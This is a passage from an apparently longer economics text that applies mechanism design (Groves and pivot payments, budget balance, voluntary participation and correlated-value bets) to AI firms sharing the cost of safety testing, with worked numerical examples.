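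Homma and colleagues then tried tables alone, without explaining the rule, on pairs of students at the Tokyo Institute of Technology. The project cost 20 and was worth 9 to one student and 13 to the other. Each student picked a whole number from 0 to 20 in each of 20 rounds, with changing partners. When the tables showed both students' earnings, students with a value of 9 chose a dominant strategy 74% of the time, and those with a value of 13 did so 82% of the time. The rates did not differ significantly when each student could see only their own earnings.

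These figures overstate how often people told the truth. For a student with a value of 9, choosing 8 earned exactly as much as choosing 9 whatever the partner did, so Homma and colleagues counted both as dominant. The students chose 8 in 224 of 400 cases and 9 in only 72. Choosing 8 usually left the partner with less. This shows that people won't necessarily choose the truthful answer when another answer pays them just as well. It isn't evidence that the students were dishonest, because they were picking numbers from a table and did not know that 9 was the "true" answer.

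Answers that pay equally well can also leave a group stuck with a bad outcome. If both students report 7, the total is 14 and they don't get the project, although it costs 20 and is worth 22 to them together. Either student could get the project by reporting 13 instead, but would then pay 13. That is more than the project is worth to one student and exactly what it is worth to the other, so neither has a reason to change their report.

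Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, call a mechanism secure if honesty is a dominant strategy and every equilibrium gives the right outcome. They proved that for a yes-or-no project, no secure mechanism can always choose the decision with the largest total gain unless one participant dictates it. Some secure mechanisms can do this without a dictator when the group chooses how much to buy. Timothy Cason and colleagues compared the pivot mechanism with a secure Groves mechanism in *Secure Implementation Experiments* (2006). Homma and colleagues report that people chose dominant strategies significantly more often under the secure mechanism.

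Suppose three firms want to spend 6, 8 and 10 on testing, and each firm's loss is the square of the difference between the budget and its ideal. The efficient budget is 8. If the first firm claims an ideal of 3, the budget falls to 7 and its own loss falls from 4 to 1. But the others' combined loss rises from 4 to 10, so the firm's Groves payment rises by 6, leaving it 3 worse off. Any lie changes the budget and leaves the liar worse off. When possible, an organiser should therefore ask firms how much testing to buy rather than whether to buy a particular suite.

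Letting firms practise may also help. In *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) studied a truthful rule for dividing a limited quantity among people who each want a certain amount. Results improved greatly when people got feedback while they could still change their reports. A mechanism designed to make the dominant strategy more obvious did not help. Organisers of a testing pool could likewise let firms enter provisional figures and see the outcome those figures would produce. But E might use such a trial run to find out D's cost.

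Despite its faults, the pivot mechanism may be better than voluntary contributions. Homma and colleagues also tested the latter, with each student offering money and the project going ahead if the offers covered its cost. When each student knew only their own earnings, the pairs funded the worthwhile project in only 103 of 400 cases, a significantly lower rate than with the pivot mechanism. But under the pivot mechanism, the student who valued the project at 9 was worse off reporting honestly than having no project, because each student's equal share of the cost was 10. A firm in that position might refuse to join.

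Saijo (2004), in *Design Science*, went much further and saw no chance of practical use for any mechanism that asks people to report their preferences. He points out that communities building parks or roads rely on officials, drafts and public hearings. He may be too pessimistic about AI firms. The students earned about $33 for two hours' work, while a firm with millions at stake can pay someone to study the rules, so confusion would probably be less common. But AI firms have at least two other reasons to lie, so a lie that costs them nothing is still a problem.

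### When firms agree on what to report

A Groves payment protects against one firm lying alone, but not against two firms lying together. In the first example, E expects to lose the job anyway, so it can agree with D to report 12.99 instead of 9. The organisers then pay D 12.99, and D can share the extra 3.99 with E. If F joins them, the price can rise until the organisers give up on the test. The organisers should therefore announce a maximum in advance, here 15, the value of the test to all three firms.

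Two firms can also push through a project that is not worth its cost if both exaggerate. Suppose A, B and C have net values of 1, 3 and 3 million dollars for the $8 million suite. These total 7, so they should not buy it. If B alone exaggerated enough to get it funded, B would pay its share of 2.67 plus 1.33 for the loss to A and C, a total of 4 for something worth 3. But if B and C each report 5, the reported total is 11, and the suite would go ahead even if either one's report were left out. Neither report changes the decision on its own, so neither firm pays anything extra. B and C each gain 0.33, and A loses 1.67.

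B and C do not have to trust each other. Once C has reported 5, B gains nothing by reporting truthfully, because the suite goes ahead anyway and B's payment stays the same. Agreements like this are easier in a small group whose members meet often, as the companies planning the Standards Authority do. Antitrust law may discourage such agreements, so lawmakers who want to make it legally safer for labs to cooperate on testing should be careful not to protect agreements about what to report.

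A price set in advance is harder to manipulate. If the organisers offer 10 and pick at random among the firms that accept, no firm can raise the price by overstating its cost. But they will sometimes pick a firm that doesn't have the lowest cost. If D and E both accept, running the test will cost 7.5 on average instead of 6.

### Reports that rivals can use

The analysis so far assumes that a report affects only the decision and the payments. But AI firms also compete for customers, staff and investors, and a rival may learn something useful from a cost report. Amir Ziv showed in 1993 that competitors who share cost information have a reason to mislead each other, even if no payment depends on what they say.

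Suppose two firms each decide how much to produce, and the market price is 30 minus their combined output. Both have a cost of 6 per unit. If each knows the other's cost, each produces 8 units and earns a profit of 64. If the first firm convinces the second that its cost is only 3, the second expects tougher competition and cuts its output to 7. The first then produces 8.5 and earns 72.25. If the first firm had convinced the second that its cost was 9, the second would have produced more, and the first firm's profit would have fallen to 56.25. Every firm therefore wants to claim a low cost, whatever its real cost is, and because its rivals know this, they learn nothing from an unverified claim.

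The direction depends on how firms compete. If they compete by setting prices for somewhat different products, a firm wants its rivals to think its costs are high, because they would then expect it to charge more and would raise their own prices.

For an AI firm, a low cost of testing probably looks like a strength, because it suggests good automated tools and engineers with time to spare. The firm may therefore want to understate its cost to rivals but overstate it to whoever divides the bill. Its choice depends on whether each dollar of exaggeration saves more in payments than it loses in business. Under the proportional split, the first dollar that A adds to its reported cost saves it about 39 cents. A will therefore overstate its cost if looking a dollar more expensive would lose it 20 cents of business, but understate it if the loss would be 60 cents.

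Groves payments remove the reward for overstating costs, so even a weak wish to look strong can lead a firm to understate them. In the first example, D can report 3 instead of 6 and still receive 9. If E is sure that D will report 6 or less, E can report 7 instead of 9 without losing anything, although this cuts the price D receives. The payments discourage E only from reporting less than D, because E would then get the job and lose money on it. If D reports 6, E will undercut D only if looking strong is worth more than 3 to E. The three firms would then spend 9 on a test that D could have run for 6.

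The organisers can weaken this motive by keeping the reports confidential, but the payments can reveal what firms reported. When D receives 9, it learns that the second-lowest report was 9. Under the proportional split, anyone who sees what A, B and C pay can work out that their reported net values are in the ratio 5 to 4 to 3.

Delay is different because both motives lead a firm to overstate its cost. A firm that says a 30-day wait would cost it $30 million is asking for better terms and also telling rivals and investors that its model is ready and will sell well. Groves payments remove only the first motive, so organisers should be most suspicious of claims about delay and check them against other evidence where they can.

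## Covering the cost without outside money

Groves payments give firms a reason to report honestly, but they don't necessarily add up to the cost of the tests. Suppose a test suite costs $12 million, and three new firms, G, H and J, have net values of $7 million, $4 million and $3 million. The net values total $14 million, so buying the suite would make the firms $2 million better off in total. If no government or foundation contributes, the firms have to raise exactly $12 million between them.

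### Too little money or too much

One Groves payment, which might be called the remainder rule, charges each firm the part of the cost that the other two firms' reported net values don't cover. H and J report 7 between them, so G pays 5. By the same calculation, H pays 2 and J pays 1. Every firm is willing to take part because each ends up 2 better off, but the organisers collect only 8 of the 12 they need.

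The shortfall of 4 has a simple cause. To make honesty pay, the remainder rule gives each firm the whole gain from the suite, which is 2. The suite produces that gain once and the organisers have to hand it out three times, so they are short by 2 × 2. With n firms whose net values total V, and a cost of K,

shortfall = (n − 1)(V − K).

The formula holds when every firm is pivotal, meaning that the other firms' net values don't cover the cost on their own. A firm that isn't pivotal pays nothing, and the formula then overstates the shortfall. If the suite cost 9 instead of 12, G would pay 2 and the others nothing, leaving a shortfall of 7 rather than the 10 the formula gives. The organisers would still be missing more than three-quarters of the cost, compared with a third when the suite cost 12, so this method covers a smaller share of the cost when the suite is a better bargain for the firms.

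The pivot mechanism raises more. It charges each firm an equal share (here 4) and taxes any firm whose report changes the decision. If the organisers ignored G's report, they would drop the suite, because H and J together would pay 8 for something worth 7 to them. G's report reverses that decision and leaves H and J worse off by 1 in total, so G pays a tax of 1. Ignoring H's or J's report would not change the decision, so neither firm pays the tax.

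| Firm | Net value | Payment, remainder rule | Gain | Payment, pivot mechanism | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G | 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| H | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| J | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| Total | 14 | 8 | 6 | 13 | 1 |

Now the organisers have 1 too much, and J is 1 worse off than if there were no suite.

They can't simply give the surplus back. If they return it in three equal parts, J wants it to be as large as possible. When J reports 1.01 instead of 3, the suite still goes ahead, but G's tax rises to 2.99 and J's refund rises from 0.33 to almost 1. H can do the same by reporting 2.01. If both try it, the reported total is only 10.02 and the suite doesn't go ahead.

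Giving the money to an outsider avoids this, as long as the firms don't benefit from the gift. If the money pays for safety research that J can read, J still has some reason to push up G's tax.

Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, shows that the pivot mechanism leaves a surplus only when at least one participant is pivotal. In a group of thousands this hardly ever happens, and the surplus shrinks towards zero as the group grows. This large-group result helps little with a handful of AI firms, because one firm's report can easily decide the outcome.

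### Why no payment rule balances exactly

Green and Laffont showed that if firms' net values can vary freely, no payment rule can make honesty a dominant strategy while always producing the efficient decision and balancing the budget exactly.

The rule would have to use Groves payments, which leave an honest firm with the total gain minus some amount that doesn't depend on its own report. Call these amounts h_G, h_H and h_J. Under the remainder rule they are all zero, and under the pivot mechanism they are 0, 2 and 3. Together the three firms therefore receive three times the total gain, minus the three amounts. If the budget balances exactly, they must receive the total gain just once, so

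h_G + h_H + h_J = 2 × (total gain).

This has to hold for every combination of net values. For example, there are eight combinations if each firm's net value is either the figure in the table (high) or 2 less (low). If all three values are high, the total gain is 2. If any is low, the values add up to 12 or less and the total gain is zero.

Each combination gives one equation. We add the four in which an even number of firms (none or two) have low values, and subtract the other four. Since h_G doesn't depend on G's own value, it is the same in any two combinations that differ only in that value. One of the two is added and the other subtracted, so h_G cancels. So do h_H and h_J, which leaves zero on the left. On the right, the combination with three high values contributes 4 and the others contribute nothing. Zero would have to equal 4, so no such amounts exist.

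D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet note in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979) that Groves and Loeb found an exception, in which certain quadratic preferences allow exact balance. The earlier example has such preferences, since the three firms want to spend 6, 8 and 10 on testing and each firm's loss is the square of the distance between its preferred budget and the chosen one.

The organisers choose a budget of 8 and charge each firm the others' combined loss, which is 4, 8 and 4. They then refund each firm two-thirds of the squared difference between the other two firms' ideal budgets, or 2.67, 10.67 and 2.67, so no firm can influence its own refund. On top of their shares of the budget, the two outer firms pay 1.33 each and the middle firm receives 2.67. Charges and refunds both total 16 here, and they would match for any three ideal budgets. This is another reason to ask firms how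 much testing to buy, although their real losses are unlikely to be exactly quadratic.

### Balancing the budget with honesty only on average

For a yes-or-no decision, the organisers can balance the budget if they accept the weaker, Bayesian kind of truthfulness. Kenneth Arrow published the method in 1979, as did d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet. Economists call it the expected externality mechanism because each firm receives a payment equal to the gain its report is expected to bring the others.

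Suppose each firm's net value is equally likely to be the figure in the table or 3 less, independently of the other firms' values, and everyone knows these odds. The suite is worth buying only if all three values are high, because otherwise they total at most 11.

The organisers start by splitting the cost equally. If the suite goes ahead, G gains 3 after paying its share, H breaks even and J loses 1. J therefore wants to stop it.

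Next, they pay each firm a reward equal to the gain the other two can expect, given the firm's report. If J reports 3, there is a 1 in 4 chance that G and H both have high values, in which case they gain 3 between them, so J's reward is 0.75. If J reports 0, the suite can't go ahead and J gets no reward. H's reward for reporting 4 is 0.5, since G and J would gain 2 between them. G's reward for reporting 7 is −0.25, meaning G pays 0.25, because H and J would lose 1 between them.

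The reward works like a Groves payment, but in expectation, so honesty is best on average.

Finally, the organisers split the cost of each firm's reward equally between the other two. J's reward depends only on J's report, because the organisers have averaged over everything G and H might report. G and H therefore can't influence what they pay towards it. This step wouldn't work with an ordinary Groves payment, because J's reward would then depend on what G and H actually report, and G could change its own bill by changing its report.

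In general, let r_i be firm i's reward, and let q be 1 if the suite goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. Firm i pays

t_i = qK/n − r_i + (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} r_j.

Each reward is paid out once and collected once, so the payments always add up to the cost. When all three values are high, G pays 4.875, H pays 3.75 and J pays 3.375, for a total of 12.

The drawback is that firms' honesty now depends on what they believe about each other. Reporting 3 earns J a reward of 0.75 but costs it 1 if the suite goes ahead, so J is honest only as long as it thinks the suite has less than a 75% chance of going ahead. If J finds out that G and H both have high values, it does better to report 0. It then loses 0.125 instead of 0.375, and the three firms miss out on a suite that would have left them 2 better off. This is a realistic worry because AI firms can learn a good deal about each other from published test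 results and from staff who change employers.

The organisers also need to know the odds, or they will set the wrong rewards. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet called the independence condition "very restrictive", but proved that balance is still possible under some weaker conditions. AI firms' net values probably move together, since a new type of attack would make testing worth more to all of them. Hellwig constructed a version that balances even when values depend on such a common shock.

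But the organisers still have to know how likely the shock is and how it affects the firms. Hellwig proved that with more than two participants, no rule that treats them all alike can be efficient, balance its budget exactly and keep them honest whatever those odds are. This is a serious obstacle for a new arrangement that has no past reports to estimate the odds from.

Some firms would also rather leave. If G's net value turns out to be 4 instead of 7, G knows that the suite won't go ahead, but it still has to help pay the other firms' rewards, at an expected cost of about 0.31. G might have agreed to this before it knew its value, especially if the others offered it a fixed sum to join, but it has no reason to agree afterwards.

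### Returning part of the surplus

Organisers who want honesty to be a dominant strategy can keep the pivot mechanism and return as much of the surplus as they can without changing any firm's incentives. Bailey proposed such rebates in 1997 and Cavallo in 2006. Under Cavallo's rule, the organisers take the other firms' reports as given and calculate the smallest surplus that any report from the remaining firm could have produced. They pay that firm 1/n of this amount. A firm can't affect its own rebate, and the rebates never total more than the organisers have collected.

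This works fairly well in auctions. *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (Odahara, 2026) gives an example in which three bidders offer 9, 6 and 1 for a single item, which could be the only free slot at a testing laboratory. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, 6. Cavallo's rule returns 0.33 to each of the top two bidders and 2 to the lowest, leaving 3.33 of the 6 undistributed.

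It returns nothing to G, H and J because the smallest possible surplus is zero in all three cases. There would have been no surplus if J had reported 4, if H had reported 5, or if G had reported 4.

Other rules do better for public projects, but their guarantees are weak for small groups. Guo (2026) reports in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* that the best rule for three participants guarantees that they keep at least two-thirds of the total value available, which includes the money they would have kept without the project. For G, H and J that total is 14, so they could still lose up to 4.67, more than twice their gain from the suite.

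Guo also proved that the guaranteed share can approach 100% as the group grows, which settled a question open since 2012. But the guarantee is informative only with thousands of participants, and the rules don't ensure that anyone would want to join. A few AI firms may find it more practical to agree in advance on an outside recipient for the surplus.

### Accepting some wrong decisions

If the organisers accept an occasional inefficient decision, they can balance the budget exactly and still make honesty a dominant strategy. Green and Laffont suggested picking one participant at random and ignoring its report. The others use the pivot mechanism among themselves, and the participant left out receives any surplus. It can't increase that surplus because its report is ignored.

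For G, H and J, suppose all three pay an equal share of the bill but only two have a say:

- If the organisers leave G out, H and J's net values total 7. That is less than their combined share of 8, so they wrongly reject the suite.
- If they leave H out, the suite goes ahead. G pays a tax of 1, which goes to H, so G pays 5, H pays 3 and J pays 4.
- If they leave J out, the suite goes ahead, nobody owes any tax and each firm pays 4.

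The firms therefore buy the suite two times out of three and gain 1.33 on average. Under the pivot mechanism they always buy it, but they gain only 1 after giving up the surplus. With these numbers, they are better off accepting some wrong decisions than giving money away.

The opposite mistake can cause a much larger loss. If taking part were so costly for J that the suite's net value to it was −10, G and H would still approve the suite whenever the organisers left J out, and the three firms would lose 11 in total. The organisers could limit this risk by excusing any firm from the tests if it gives up their benefits, but J could then avoid its share of the bill too.

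Mishra and Sharma (2018), in *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms*, looked for the best way to make this trade in single-item auctions, among rules in which a bidder's chance of winning depends only on how its bid ranks. With 14 or more bidders, their rule gives the item to the bidder who values it most more than 99% of the time. With eight or fewer, they could not improve on Green and Laffont's method, which picks that bidder five times in six with six bidders and two times in three with three. The compromise therefore works worst in groups as small as the Frontier Model Forum.

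### Keeping firms unsure which payment rule will apply

In August 2026, Odahara proposed a way to balance the budget that keeps the efficient decision. The organisers publish several payment schedules before the firms report. Afterwards they choose one based on an outside event that no one involved can control and that is unrelated to the reports. Every schedule balances exactly, but the firms differ on which one they think would be worst for them.

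Under the pivot mechanism, G, H and J would pay 5, 4 and 4, a total of 13, which is 1 more than the 12 needed. The organisers could offer two schedules instead, each raising exactly 12. Under Schedule 1, G pays 5, and H and J share the surplus, so they pay 3.5 each. Under Schedule 2, H and J pay 4 each, and G gets the whole surplus back, so it also pays 4. The most any firm could pay is what it would have paid under the pivot mechanism, so a firm that judges the arrangement by its worst case has exactly the same reasons to be honest as before.

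Odahara proved that, provided the organisers fix in advance which schedule is worst for each firm, such a repair is possible if and only if the original payments always cover the cost. The repair can return G's extra 1, but it can't cover the shortfall of 4 that the remainder rule leaves.

The method depends heavily on firms thinking only about the worst case. If J thinks the two schedules are equally likely, it can gain by reporting 1.01 instead of 3. This raises the surplus to 2.99, and J's payment under Schedule 1 falls from 3.5 to about 2.5. Its payment under Schedule 2 stays at 4, so J saves about 0.5 on average.

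Companies with finance departments seem more likely to calculate the average outcome than to plan only for the worst one. If the firms buy a test suite every year, they can also count how often each schedule comes up. Odahara therefore recommends the method mainly for one-off settlements or changing conditions, and suggests ordinary rebates where the organisers may keep some money.

The method also doesn't make an unwilling firm want to join. Odahara showed that a firm that judges by its worst case is willing to take part under the new schedules exactly when it was willing under the original payments. J's worst case is still to pay 4 for something worth 3 to it, and even under Schedule 1 it loses 0.5.

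One of the paper's results combines honesty, exact balance and willing participation, but it assumes that no participant places a negative value on a decision. That assumption fails here because buying the suite is worth −1 to J once J has to pay an equal share of the bill. The organisers could satisfy the assumption by leaving the bill out of J's value and using the remainder rule, but then they would be 4 short and the repair would be impossible.

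A firm that agreed to join could still object once it sees which schedule applies. If nobody knows anything about the odds of each schedule being chosen, the organisers can ensure that no firm ever pays more than it would have under the original payments. That protection fails in ordinary auctions that raise money if every schedule has some guaranteed chance of being chosen, however small. Odahara proved that any set of schedules that balances exactly and preserves the original incentives will then sometimes leave a participant worse off than if it had stayed away. In one version of the three-bidder auction, each of three schedules has at least a 27% chance of applying, and under one of them the winner pays 14 for an item worth 9 to it.

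## Testing whether every firm would agree to join

Firm J would refuse to pay 4 for a suite that is worth 3 to it, and in a voluntary arrangement nobody can make it pay. The organisers could charge J less, but then G and H would have a reason to report values as low as J's. Before they invite anyone, organisers can estimate the most they could collect from firms that are free both to misreport and to leave.

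The estimate assumes that if any firm refuses, there is no arrangement and every firm gets zero. This fits a two-firm exchange like the one between OpenAI and Anthropic, which either company can end by declining. In a larger group, the others might go ahead without the firm that refused, and that firm might benefit from their published results. Refusing would then be more attractive, so any arrangement that can't attract every firm under the estimate's assumption would also fail to do so in this case.

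### How much the organisers can collect

Suppose each firm's net value is either 1 or 3 (in millions of dollars), with equal odds and independently of the other firms' values. The suite costs 1.5 for each firm in the group, so two firms face a bill of 3. Buying it is efficient unless both firms have the low value, so they should buy it 75% of the time.

A low-value firm gets the suite only if the other firm has a high value, which happens half the time. It will pay up to 1 when that happens, or 0.5 on average. A high-value firm that reports honestly always gets the suite, which it values at 3. If it claimed a low value, it would get the suite half the time and pay 1 for it, for an average gain of 1. The organisers must leave it at least that much as an information rent, so they can charge it no more than 2. High and low values are equally common, so the most the organisers can collect is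 an average of 1.25 per firm, or 2.5 from both. The suite costs 3 and is provided 75% of the time, so the expected payments cover the expected cost of 2.25.

A simple set of charges achieves this. When the suite goes ahead, a low-value firm pays 1 and the high-value firms share the rest. A high-value firm then gains 1.25 on average by being honest and 1 by lying.

With three firms, the suite costs 4.5, and buying it is efficient unless all three have low values, so it should be bought 87.5% of the time. A firm that reports a low value still gets the suite three times in four. A high-value firm could therefore gain 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 by lying, so the organisers can charge it at most 1.5 if it is to report truthfully. They can collect an average of 0.75 from a low-value firm. Payments therefore average 1.125 per firm, or about 3.38 for all three, which is less than the expected cost of 3.94, so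 the three firms can't always make the efficient decision.

### The corrected-value test

The same steps work for other values and other rules. Let v_L and v_H be the low and high values, p the chance that a firm's value is high, and Q_L and Q_H the chances that the suite goes ahead when a firm reports low or high. The organisers can collect at most v_L Q_L from a low-value firm and

v_H Q_H − (v_H − v_L) Q_L

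from a high-value firm, where the part subtracted is the information rent. Weighting these amounts by how common each value is gives an average payment of

p v_H Q_H + (1 − p) [v_L − (p/(1 − p)) (v_H − v_L)] Q_L.

The expression in square brackets is the low value corrected for rent, which economists call a virtual value. Here it is 1 − 2 = −1. When the suite goes ahead with a low-value firm in the group, the organisers collect 1 from that firm but give up 2 in rent to keep high-value firms from reporting low values. The high value stays at 3 because firms have no reason to exaggerate their values.

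Now write ψ_i for firm i's corrected value and K for the bill, and let q be 1 if the suite goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. The arrangement can pay for itself only if

E[(ψ_1 + … + ψ_n − K) q] ≥ 0,

where E means the average over all combinations of values. If a rule passes this test, and a higher report never makes the suite less likely to go ahead, then there are payments that make firms both honest and willing to join. The test asks only that payments cover the cost on average. When values are independent, organisers can turn that into an exact balance by the method of the expected externality mechanism.

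Firms' values can also vary continuously. Xi and Xie (2021), in *Strength in Numbers*, give the corrected value for that case as

ψ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v),

where F(v) is the chance that a firm's value is v or less and f(v) is the density at v. If every value between 1 and 3 is equally likely, this comes to 2v − 3, which again runs from −1 to 3.

For three firms, the test of the efficient rule looks like this:

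| Firms with high values | Chance | Sum of corrected values | Sum minus the bill of 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3/8 | 1 | −3.5 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 9 | 4.5 |

Buying the suite when two or three firms have high values adds 0.75 to the average, while always buying it when only one does would subtract 1.31. The organisers can therefore afford to buy it in only 4/7 of the cases where one firm has a high value, which they could choose by drawing lots. This lowers the overall chance of buying the suite to 50% + (4/7 × 37.5%), or 71%.

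For ten firms with a bill of 15, the sum minus the bill is 4h − 25, where h is the number of firms with high values. This is positive only if at least seven firms have high values, although buying is efficient with three or more. The surplus from those cases lets the organisers also buy whenever six firms have high values and 47% of the time when five do, but never when fewer do. The table gives results for several group sizes, including six, the size of the Frontier Model Forum when its members signed their agreement.

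| Firms | Efficient chance of buying | Best chance if every firm must agree | Share of the efficient gain achieved | Most a high-value firm would pay on average under the efficient rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 71% | 95% | 1.50 |
| 6 | 89% | 62.5% | 90% | 1.28 |
| 10 | 94.5% | 49% | 73% | 1.12 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 1.6% | 2% | 1.00 |

The small groups keep more of the possible gain than you would expect from their chances of buying the suite, because the organisers give up the least valuable purchases first. Three firms lose only 5% of the possible gain. When only one of them has a high value, the suite is worth 5 to the group and costs 4.5, so refusing it loses 0.5.

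But the organisers have to stick to their refusals. If the draw goes against the suite and the reports are public, all three firms can see that they would be better off buying it, so they have good reason to reopen the talks. A high-value firm that expects this can claim a low value with less risk, and the organisers can then no longer collect enough even for the 71%.

### The two-party theorem

The best-known theorem about this conflict concerns one buyer and one seller. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) assumed that each side knows only its own valuation of an object, that the two valuations are independent, and that each can fall anywhere in a range. They also assumed that both sides are risk-neutral, meaning they judge a deal by its average gain. If the two ranges overlap, no bargaining procedure that both sides would join can produce a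 sale exactly when the buyer values the object more, unless an outsider adds money.

For example, one AI firm might offer to test another's model for a fee. Suppose the tester's cost and the customer's gain are each equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. Under the best possible procedure, the deal goes ahead only if the gain exceeds the cost by at least 0.25. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already found a simple bargaining game that produces this result. Each side names a price, and if the customer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. The firms then make a deal 28% of the time instead of the efficient 50%, and get 84% of the possible gain. An outsider who wanted every worthwhile deal to go through would have to contribute 1/6 on average, which equals the two firms' average combined gain from those deals.

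Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed why the assumption about ranges is necessary. If the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 leads to a trade exactly when the buyer values the good more than the seller does. If valuations anywhere in between are also possible, even with a very small probability, every voluntary procedure will sometimes fail.

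The two-firm success in the table depends on the same kind of gap. It agrees with an example in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman, 2004), where two participants who each value a public good at 0 or 1 can decide efficiently as long as it costs no more than 2/3. Subtracting 1 from each firm's value and 2 from the bill, then halving everything, turns the suite into a good that costs 0.5. But if the two firms' values can fall anywhere between 1 and 3, the corrected-value test fails. The organisers then have to refuse to buy the suite unless the reports total about 3.7, although it costs 3. They buy it 63% of the time instead of the efficient 87.5%, and the firms get 91% of the possible gain.

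Garratt and Pycia found a different exception in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*. Two parties can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if their valuations depend strongly enough on how much money they have. This probably doesn't help large companies sharing a bill of a few million dollars. It might apply to an agreement that could delay a major product, where the sums are large even for them.

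### Why large groups fail

The large-group theorems come from two papers published about a year apart. One is *Pollution claim settlements under private information* (Rob, 1989), in which a plant owner has to compensate every resident for pollution. Only the residents know how much the pollution harms them, so each has a reason to exaggerate. *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman, 1999) describes Rob's result. With enough residents, the owner can't pay what they ask and still make a profit, so the plant doesn't operate even when it should. AI firms that exaggerate the cost of taking part are in the same position as the residents.

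Mailath and Postlewaite proved in general that if everyone must agree and participants' values are independent, the chance that the group approves an efficient project goes to zero as the group grows. The last column of the table shows why. Under the efficient rule, one false low report cuts the chance of buying the suite by 50 percentage points in a group of two, 25 in a group of three and 7 in a group of ten. In a group of 100 it makes practically no difference. Lying always saves a firm about the same amount of money, so as the risk of losing the suite by lying shrinks, the organisers can charge a high-value firm little more than a low-value one.

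Participants may fail to agree to a project even when they all know that agreeing is efficient. In an example from Mailath and Postlewaite, the chance that they agree goes to zero as the group grows. The 100 firms in the table are close to this case. The chance that their values total less than the bill is below one in a million, yet they buy the suite only 1.6% of the time. They know that the group can afford the suite, but not which firms can afford to pay more than 1.

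To be sure of success, firms need to know that even their lowest possible values add up to at least the bill. The organisers can then charge each firm its lowest possible value, and no firm has a reason to lie or leave. In the example, this means the suite can cost no more than 1 per firm.

### How many firms is "many"

The frontier of AI has between three and ten firms, depending on who is counting, so a theorem about what happens as the number goes to infinity is only a warning. Neeman (2004) reports that the chance in Mailath and Postlewaite's proof declines in proportion to 1/n^(1/4), and that Nabil Al-Najjar and Rann Smorodinsky later sharpened this to 1/√n. The chance halves when the group grows sixteenfold at the slower rate, or fourfold at the faster one, but neither rate gives the chance for a group of six.

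Organisers can use the corrected-value test once they have estimated the range of values. In the example, groups of three to six firms lose no more than about a tenth of the possible gain, while a group of ten loses more than a quarter. If the real numbers are similar, the problem described by the large-group theorems is minor for a founding group of three, but it might be serious for a body that needs the consent of every developer with a capable model.

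The decline isn't perfectly smooth, because four firms would lose nothing. If just one of them had a high value for the suite, the four together would exactly break even on it, so refusing it would leave them no worse off.

A more expensive suite can even be easier to agree on. If the suite for three firms cost 5.5 instead of 4.5, it would be worth buying only if at least two firms had high values. A high-value firm that lied would cut the chance of buying the suite from 75% to 25%, so it would report honestly even if it had to pay up to 1.75. The firms could raise 3 on average, more than the expected cost of 2.75. Like the success with two firms, this result depends on the gap between the low value of 1 and the high value of 3.

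### When one firm's value tells something about another's

The impossibility theorems assume that knowing one firm's value doesn't help predict its rivals' values. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that when it does help, organisers can use bets to stop firms from lying while leaving them almost no information rent.

Suppose two firms each think there is a 2/3 chance that the other has the same value. The organisers attach a bet to every report. A firm wins 2 if the other firm's report matches its own and loses 4 if it doesn't. For an honest firm, the bet is worth (2/3 × 2) − (1/3 × 4) = 0. A high-value firm that reports a low value expects a match only a third of the time, so the bet costs it 2 on average. This loss cancels the most it could gain by lying, and the organisers can charge every firm its full value. In Neeman's 2004 version, the bet depends only on the other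 participant's report, so honesty is still best whatever the other reports.

The bets have to be much larger if the firms' values are only weakly related. If the chance of a match is 51%, a firm has to win 49 or lose 51 for the same effect, even though the suite is worth at most 3 to it. A firm that dislikes risk, or that can refuse to pay after losing, won't take part. Two firms could also agree to report the same value and win both bets.

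Someone also has to be on the other side of the bet. If another member collects what a firm loses, that member has a reason to misreport so that the firm appears to have lied. Kosenok and Severinov (2002), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, found when the members can manage without an outside banker. They need two conditions:

- No type's beliefs about the other firms can be a blend of what that firm would believe if it were of other types. This is Crémer and McLean's condition.
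- However firms misreport, the resulting pattern of reports must clear at least one firm, when it reports a particular type, of having been the only liar.

If both conditions hold, a single mechanism can get firms to report truthfully, make efficient decisions, balance the budget exactly and leave every firm willing to join. With three or more participants, nearly all patterns of related types meet both conditions, provided no participant has more possible types than there are combinations of the other participants' types. Kosenok and Severinov also showed that a member who already knows its own type can propose such a mechanism and keep the whole gain. This could worry a small developer invited to join a body whose rules the largest labs wrote.

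Neeman (2004) argues that this apparent escape from the impossibility theorems rests on a hidden assumption, that anyone who knows a participant's beliefs about the others can work out its value. Suppose two AI firms both know of a new way to misuse models, so both expect their rivals to want more testing, but only one has engineers to spare. Because the two firms have the same beliefs, no bet on other firms' reports can reveal that their net values differ.

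Neeman proved that once the organisers know everyone's beliefs, any remaining uncertainty about one member's values is independent of the uncertainty about another's. If every belief is compatible with more than one value, and the cost grows at least in proportion to the group, the chance of success again goes to zero as the group grows. When firms whose values don't match their beliefs are rare, however, the loss is small. In Neeman's two-person example, it goes to zero as such cases become rarer. Kosenok and Severinov defend the assumption that beliefs reveal values for some industries, such as mining, where a firm can learn from one geological survey both what a site is worth to it and what rivals probably think. An AI firm may learn both from its evidence about a shared danger, but it can't learn what rivals think from its own staff shortages.

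Pesendorfer (1998) tried to keep the advantage of related types without the large fines in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*. In this model, people's opinions of a polluting plant are related because they have heard the same scientific findings, and the organisers may pay people but never charge them. The efficient decision becomes possible again when there are many people.

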